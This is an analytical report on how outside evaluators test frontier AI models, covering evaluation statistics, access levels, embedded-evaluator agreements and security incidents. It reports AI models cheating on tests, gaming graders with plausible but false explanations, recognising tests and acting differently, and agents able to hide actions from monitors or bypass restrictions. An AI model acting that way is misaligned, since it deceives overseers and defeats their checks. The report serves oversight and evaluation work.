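It's also risky to assume that a finding about one model holds for the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour, Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that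 had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. The work took a couple of days, mostly in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, Fable 5.2 could game a safety test that Fable 5.1, just one release earlier, could not.

More runs cannot rule out sabotage on their own. UK AISI listed several reasons why it might have missed sabotage by Opus 4.6. The model might sabotage research extremely rarely, in which case a larger sample would help. Or it might wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. In that case, 3,000 clean runs, or however many more, would bound only how often it misbehaves when it suspects that someone is watching. To test for that, evaluators need more realistic tests, evidence from real use or, as Apollo Research (2026) argues, access to the model's internals.

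### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a failure before they can count failures. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how METR treated the model's cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR usually counts such attempts as failures. Two of the three estimates also had wide confidence intervals.

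| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. But if it could have done the task honestly, the failure understates its ability. Leaving the attempts out assumes neither success nor failure, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

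METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies on OpenAI's evidence much more than a reader would expect from an outside measurement.

All this concerns the cheating that METR detected. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models in UK AISI's hacking tests. The institute reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published scores, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone uncaught. That is itself a clean result, and its value depends on how well the readers can spot cheating. When peralice skimmed runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating,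 Fable 5.2's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. Anthropic's first search for security incidents similarly missed some that were in the records.

### What an evaluator must report

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests that readers ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Readers can answer these questions only if the evaluator gives enough detail. The table lists the minimum detail needed and compares it with Anthropic's system card summary of UK AISI's test of Opus 4.6, which is better than most such summaries.

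| What to report | Why a reader needs it | What the card gives for UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested, with its settings and safeguards | To check that the result applies to the released model | An early snapshot, with later confirmation that the findings appear to hold for the final model |
| Effort, including time, access and elicitation | To judge whether a determined user could get more out of the model | Three working days |
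| Sample, including the number of runs and distinct scenarios | To work out the 3/n bound | Percentages and "a limited number" of scenarios, but no number of runs |
| Detection ability | To work out how far a pass should lower suspicion | Nothing |
| Limits | To see which risks the result leaves open | Rare or delayed sabotage, test recognition, and risks other than sabotage |

Evaluation reports often omit sample sizes. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* found that many of OpenAI's reported results omit the number of trials, and that Anthropic switched between averages of 5 and 10 trials on the same science benchmark. Sample sizes are easy to report and affect how a result should be interpreted. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence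 interval is 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

ISED also asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, explain the scoring and disclose conflicts of interest. Some details should stay private, such as working attacks on a model's safeguards, or test questions that could end up in the next model's training data. In these cases, ISED asks evaluators to describe how they built and checked the test without publishing its contents, and to share more with governments and the developer. None of the items in the table requires an evaluator to publish an attack.

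Detection ability is the hardest item to supply, and ISED's list doesn't include it. A developer can estimate it by planting known flaws in copies of a model and counting how many the evaluator finds. An evaluator who found 6 out of 10 would have an estimated detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, a rough figure with its margin of error would give readers something better than a guess to use in the updating calculation.

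## What evaluators need to see

An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to plant flaws in copies of a model or confirm which version it is testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that cooperation into access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator can have plenty of one and little of the others, such as a month of chat access but no information about the training data, or full training records but only a few days to study them.

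### Access to the model

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface and check some claims about the product, such as the claim that it refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. These tests don't show whether the model is capable of explaining this, because refusal training and filters would hide that capability. Limits on the number of requests can also leave a tester with too few runs for sound statistics, and the results come too late to affect the release.

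Each row of the table adds a kind of access and gives an example of a claim that an evaluator could not properly check without it. The examples are hypothetical.

| What the evaluator gets | Claim it can now check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model before release | The safeguards will hold on release day | The evaluator looks for tricks that defeat the filters while the developer can still fix them |
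| Versions without filters or refusal training | The model lacks a dangerous ability and isn't just declining to show it | With nothing to stop it answering, the model still gets the pathogen question wrong |
| The raw chain of thought | A low score reflects the model's best effort | The written reasoning shows an honest failed attempt, not a plan to underperform |
| The probability of each word | A bad answer is rare, not just unseen | The opening words of a harmful reply have a one-in-a-million chance |
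| Fine-tuning | Users who retrain the model won't bring out the ability | After training on expert answers, the model still fails new questions |
| Activations, the signals inside the network | The model doesn't silently recognise tests | The signals linked to test recognition stay quiet during the test |
| Control over activations | Good behaviour doesn't depend on the model recognising a test | The evaluator suppresses those signals and the behaviour stays the same |
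| Gradients and weights | The model has no hidden trigger and is the one due for release | The evaluator searches for trigger phrases and computes the model's fingerprint itself |

Access to a model's probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and then picking one. An evaluator who sees these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular reply directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs. The chance of one reply isn't the total risk, because a model can phrase a harmful reply in many ways, but it can reveal dangers that a few hundred runs would miss.

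Evaluators most need to see activations when a model recognises tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the activations, and a tool that puts activations into words. It found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model wrote down.

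A probe can show that a model may have recognised a test, but not that this changed what it did. Finding that out takes an experiment. When Apollo and OpenAI removed remarks about being tested from o3's written reasoning, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning partway through, which evaluators don't normally get. Similar edits to eight open-weight models changed little, so the effect seems to vary between models, which is a reason to let evaluators run the experiment on each new one.

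Gradients measure how much a model's output would change if its inputs or parameters changed slightly. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) explains that odd patterns in gradients can expose a backdoor, in which a particular phrase makes the model misbehave. Evaluators can look for these patterns with what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run any analysis on the model without copying its parameters.

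Researchers usually divide access into black-box (questions and answers), grey-box (a limited view of the internals) and white-box (full access), but they define these categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model version without refusal training as black-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, include training data and development documents in white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat these materials as information, not model access. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "white-box access" alone what evaluators were able to do, so evaluators should list it in their reports.

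### How the case against black-box testing developed

A few years ago, outsiders were still arguing that they needed special access. The US government agency NTIA wrote in its 2024 recommendation *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* that independent evaluators "will sometimes need access" to AI systems. That year, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025 that black-box testing mostly amounted to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe".

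By January 2026, access had improved for some evaluators, who could read the chain of thought and had more time. But Charnock and colleagues found that access was still inconsistent and that evaluators often couldn't verify what developers told them. Meanwhile, developers had begun to use white-box methods in their own safety tests.

Apollo now argues that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, since it tests for the behaviour that white-box methods help reveal. It's still a good rule, because a developer can hardly call a method impractical after using it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, wants policymakers to standardise access because models increasingly detect tests, which is also the underlying reason for Apollo's proposal.

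In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised evaluators employee-like access, although thezvi judged that OpenAI's first agreements fell short of it.

### Information about the model and the company

Some facts about a model are very hard to discover by testing it. Charnock and colleagues sort these facts into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards. They grade disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive, and the grades differ mainly in how much the evaluator has to accept without checking.

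Suppose a developer claims to have removed dangerous virology from its training data. With minimal disclosure, the evaluator gets a list of the excluded topics. With substantial disclosure, it also gets an estimate of how much dangerous material the filter missed. In both cases, the evaluator has to trust what the developer reports. With comprehensive disclosure, it can check the claim by searching the data for virology papers.

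Deployment settings help explain a result. A model may fail to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge or because it was instructed not to in its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). The software that lets a model use tools and work in steps can also greatly change the same model's performance.

A developer can disclose as little about its internal test results as a yes or no. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such an attestation is useful, but evaluators could learn much more from the full reports and transcripts, including whether the developer tested badly or reported only results with the safeguards switched on. Those results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone breaks the safeguards.

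An evaluator can learn which safeguards exist from a list, and how well the developer thinks they work from their error rates. If the evaluator can also query a filter separately from the model, it can find out whether the filter or the model stopped a dangerous request. This matters because if the model would have answered, the safeguard depends entirely on the filter continuing to work.

Incident records and conversations with staff matter most for risks inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show whether the company's monitors cover every model in use or how staff respond to an alarm.

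GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, co-authored by Charnock, recommends continuous assessments with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. These would cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. There is a strong case for talking to staff, because an engineer may know that a monitor has been off since spring even if no document mentions it. However, the engineer's remark is only an informal assurance until the evaluator finds the gap in the logs.

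### Time

Evaluators' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The recorded access period for GPT-5 that year was two to three weeks. Short access periods continued into 2026, when SecureBio had four days with Astra.

In three weeks or less, evaluators can try basic prompts, public benchmarks and familiar attacks. They usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs to perform at its best, or rerun tests that went wrong. So a short evaluation can support the claim that a model has no obvious weaknesses, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues.

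They assume that staffing stays the same, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. That may not hold in a field this small. Twenty days from two people who are also testing another developer's model can be worth less than ten from a full team.

More time also makes it more likely that the model will change during the evaluation, and the results would then apply to an older version. One solution is to start early and keep the last few days for rerunning the most important tests on the version due for release.

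### Three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. They match these levels to phrases in the EU Code, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it concretely.

| Level | Model access | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
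| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

These levels would give readers a quick idea of what an evaluator could see. They describe access only, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

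The scheme's weakness is that a claim may need a lot of one kind of access and none of another. Checking whether a developer filtered its training data takes comprehensive information but no access to activations. Using AL1 for minor updates is also risky, because the developer would probably decide which updates are minor, and Fable 5.2 may show how much a model can change in one release. The levels are useful labels, but an evaluator should decide what access it needs based on the claim it has to check.

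### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take it back. More limited access can still leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used word probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture, and they warn that activations and gradients might let someone recover parts of the weights. Evaluators who work for several developers can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

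Some of the information is private or dangerous in itself. Training data can include personal details, and Tlaie and Farrell describe attacks that can reconstruct training records from a model's outputs. A transcript of a biology test may contain hazardous instructions, and a list of ways to get past a filter would help attackers. Staff also have to supervise the evaluators, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

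In a project that Google supported, Hurel and colleagues worked with 39 experts to develop a fuller list of risks, including stolen credentials, accidental exposure, tampering with the model, and evaluators keeping access after their work ends. They rate how severe each risk is for each type of access, so that a developer can add protections where they matter instead of refusing access entirely.

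The most useful protection is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. Evaluators can run white-box tests through a restricted interface or work on site. For documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that other industries already use, such as secure reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened what. Each evaluator should see only what the job requires. Standard terms and a dedicated contact at the developer would save time.

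Cryptographic tools could eventually help verify evaluations without exposing confidential information, but they are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on the largest models. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run an evaluator's test on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about data is true without revealing the data.

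Contracts add confidentiality agreements and rules about what evaluators may do with the model. These terms need careful drafting, because a clause that protects a trade secret can also be used to hide a bad finding.

This weakens the case for a blanket refusal, though it doesn't remove the risk. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Eighteen months later, Anthropic had its first embedded evaluator.

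### METR's two security incidents

Evaluators also have to protect what developers give them. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year that it considered near-misses.

In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an app the researcher had built with AI silently turned off the login requirement, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets software use a developer's models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 in credits.

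METR was slow to notice because it was used to heavy traffic and strange errors from its own tests. The developer had donated the credits, so METR had no bill to alert it, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have let someone read unpublished test data. The viewer's database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but some output from sensitive ones had ended up in it by accident. METR took the viewer down while responding to the attack, then put it back up a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually found the bug and told METR.

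METR and its security consultants believe the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. The March theft also supports limiting what each person can see, because the researcher's key worked only for public models. In May that separation partly failed, and METR was lucky that the person who found the bug reported it. METR has since hired a security lead, isolated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys.

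A developer could fairly cite these incidents when asking an evaluator to improve its security before getting more access. They are weaker grounds for refusing white-box tests on the developer's own servers, where the evaluator holds far less sensitive material that could leak. METR says the sensitive material it handles includes model outputs, access keys and business secrets, but it doesn't mention weights.

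### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from evaluations now that AI companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. The paper is right to distinguish access from evidence. Anthropic had complete access to its own transcripts in July, but its hurried first search still missed an incident. An outside evaluator with the same access and method could easily have missed it too.

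More access can make evidence harder to interpret. A model that an evaluator has fine-tuned or steered differs from the one the public will use, so bad behaviour may come from the alteration. Anka Reuel, a Stanford PhD candidate who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, introduces many more sources of variance. "It's a mess," she said. More access can also reduce the time available for testing, since an evaluator who has four days and spends two learning unfamiliar tools has only two left to test the model.

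Deeper access also makes the public more dependent on the evaluator's word. Almost nobody else can check what an evaluator saw in a company's confidential logs, whereas anyone can rerun a test on a public model. In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask embedded evaluators to be transparent about their methods, findings, access and terms. Readers would then know what an evaluator could have found, but not how well it searched.

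More access doesn't always produce better evidence, but with too little, even a highly skilled evaluator can't check some claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. This is the right place to start, because the claim determines which access is worth having.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. To check this, the evaluator needs the monitor's logs and a list of running agents from the company's computing records, not from the monitoring team. It can then look for agents missing from the logs, and have a harmless test agent break a rule to see whether that triggers an alert. White-box access to the model wouldn't help with either check. Spending a week in the office interviewing the head of monitoring would give the evaluator more access than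 most outsiders get, but it would still be relying on her account.

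## Agreements that place evaluators inside AI companies

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators work in their offices. Each arrangement has an agreement that specifies what the evaluators may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. The publication terms matter most to the public, because outsiders can't learn about a broken monitor from an evaluator who isn't allowed to mention it.

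### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

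They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass security restrictions and act with the full permissions of its user. In March, one METR employee had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and had also found new vulnerabilities. In each case, one or two outsiders found vulnerabilities within three weeks that the company's own staff had apparently missed in monitoring it relied on, which is good evidence that inside access is worth having.

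The public learned much less from the pilot than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. So if the summary doesn't mention a type of flaw, readers can't infer that the evaluators found none. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

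After attacks on the system revealed vulnerabilities, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every one affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. The evaluators assessed the monitor as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise. Someone would have to repeat the attacks on the current version to know whether they still work. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another monitor assessment, which would be a good opportunity to do this.

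### The September pledges

The companies had already promised much more when that summary appeared. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that AI companies bring external evaluators into their labs. According to thezvi, Anthropic pledged employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September, calling it "employee-like access".

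Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which links to posts by both men, by Elon Musk, and by the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The letter turns the general idea into five minimum conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- **Variety.** The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
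- **Transparency.** Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board unfiltered. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
- **Protection.** The company doesn't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive them.
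- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk work see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to employees one-on-one.

Agreeing on terms proved harder than making pledges. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Careful drafting can let readers know when this conflict has affected a report, but it can't remove the conflict. On 14 October, METR published its own proposal for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions.

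### METR at Anthropic

The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This comes close to meeting the Forum's condition on access.

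Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell when evidence is missing and whether METR thinks the omission is justified. They could not learn either from the summary of the OpenAI pilot.

Press accounts differ on how the agreement treats customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA reports that all three are off limits to METR. An earlier CNA story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says that Anthropic may redact the first two and certain details of the architecture. If METR can see the architecture but not describe it, its conclusions can take the architecture into account and readers lose only part of the explanation, but if METR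 can't see it, METR can't check any safety claim that depends on it. For example, a model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning it has to write out in words that a monitor can read.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less. The company is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
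| Middle | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Highest | Employee-like | Similar to the middle tier |

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also in a lower tier than METR for now, although Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership first.

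A favourable report from the lowest tier deserves more caution than one from METR. If Anthropic must approve a report before publication, readers may see only those it was comfortable with, even if each one is honest.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Both arrangements involve a daily presence, but Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away.

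### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists common protocols on matters such as scoping, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but the four organizations have very different jobs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, compared with about six person-weeks for the summer pilot. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also far smaller, with three researchers on site for six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).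 The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the agreement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models for six weeks, starting in early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can request more access, which OpenAI can decline, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

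However, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Suppose OpenAI's tests work well on its released models but miss deception in its newest internal one. Transluce would tell the board committee, which receives the full findings, but its public report might not show the problem. The board could act before a release, but customers and researchers would not know that the tests had failed. This restriction weakens one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, which is that, as GovAI argues, many risks depend on how developers use their models internally.

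METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It will use checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators to ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

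Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi likens this to contract work, which seems right. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a relying party shouldn't count it as an independent check on a release.

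The table compares the summer pilot, METR's agreement with Anthropic, and the two November agreements with the most detailed public terms.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and duration | One researcher each for three weeks | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
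| Systems and documents | Internal code and documentation | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with some exclusions | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff, and others once Apollo has involved OpenAI | Pre-approved researchers |
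| Payment | METR takes none | None | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own assessments, with no veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Sensitive information, with no independent right to disclose redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

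OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact almost any piece of evidence, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The Forum, by contrast, would allow redactions only for critical interests. Transluce can still tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo has a similar right.

The two new OpenAI pilots with fixed dates also fall short of GovAI's recommendation of continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who visit for six weeks can't tell whether a company keeps its monitors running after they leave. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not finalised the details.

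### What Apollo can publish from conversations

Apollo's rule for conversations with employees shows how a publication term can change what a report proves. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that someone switched off a monitor during part of a training run.

Apollo can talk to an engineer whom OpenAI has pre-approved. For other engineers, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

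The engineer's word alone isn't enough for Apollo to publish the claim that the monitor was off. Apollo must either get OpenAI to attest to it formally or establish it independently, for instance by finding a gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no proof, Apollo must leave the claim out of its report, but it may tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits the report's conclusions.

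There is a good case for this rule, because one engineer can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and the rule gives Apollo a strong reason to look for records. But the resulting report can contain two kinds of statement, and readers need to know which kind they are reading. If Apollo found the gap in the logs, it has verified the claim, even if OpenAI later redacts the logs themselves. If OpenAI attested to the gap, readers have OpenAI's formal word, printed in Apollo's report. An attestation that the monitor was off is generally credible, because OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing fact, but an attestation that it was always on deserves no more trust than the same statement in OpenAI's own system card.

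The rule has a larger effect on what readers can conclude when the report contains no bad news. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 assessments like Apollo's, 200 of the companies have a serious gap in their monitoring. In 120 of those 200, an employee tells the evaluator about the gap. The evaluator independently confirms 60 of these cases, and the company refuses to attest to the other 60. Companies without a gap also refuse an attestation in 80 cases, perhaps because the employee was wrong or the subject was confidential.

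| What the report contains | Companies with a gap | Companies without a gap | Chance of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confirmed gap | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| No confirmed gap, but a refusal to attest | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Neither | 80 | 720 | 10% |

If evaluators couldn't report refusals, the last two rows would look the same to readers, and the chance of a gap behind any report without a confirmed one would be 15%. The right to report a refusal is useful because it lets readers distinguish a group of companies they should worry about from a larger group they can trust somewhat more. It is most useful if Apollo can say what OpenAI declined to attest to, since a bare statement that it declined would be hard to interpret.

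The restrictions on whom Apollo can talk to may do more damage than the attestation rule. If they halved the number of employees who came forward about a gap, the chance that a gap exists despite a report with no finding and no refusal would rise from 10% to about 16%, because Apollo can't report a refusal about a gap it never heard of. The attestation rule could also discourage employees from talking. If only three people know that a monitor was off, a request to attest to it may reveal who spoke. Private interviews, which METR proposed in October, would help with the first problem but only partly with the second.

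OpenAI lists employee discussions and attestation among its general protocols, so a similar rule may apply to the other assessors.

### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Critics compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's pledge as soon as the company announced them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back.

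Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. For example, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they are important to key safety claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. She added that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the pre-approved list.

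The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI's point about standards is only partly convincing, because it could have followed the conditions the Forum had published two months earlier or the more generous agreement Anthropic had announced in October, though neither binds it.

OpenAI does better on some of the Forum's other conditions. It has embedded several organisations with different skills, while Anthropic has only one in its highest tier. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce has a route to a board committee. Transluce presumably doesn't regard these terms as sufficient, since it calls its pilot "a first step" and its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. thezvi welcomed the agreements, describing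 the work as valuable and the evaluators as credible, but noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

### Apollo's four claims

Narrow access does less harm if the evaluator chooses it to fit a specific claim. Apollo will assess four:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
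3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

This design lets readers compare Apollo's access with what each claim requires. For the first claim, Apollo needs to know what training rewarded. Its earlier work with OpenAI gives some reason for doubt, because it found that models can increasingly favour satisfying the grader over doing what users ask as reinforcement learning progresses. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a full assessment of a training run as one that can cover reward signals and training environments as well as checkpoints and data. OpenAI's list of materials for the first stage includes checkpoints, "relevant training data" and records of interventions, but it doesn't name reward signals or environments. These may fall under training data, but if they don't, Apollo will have to judge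 the incentives without seeing the rewards directly.

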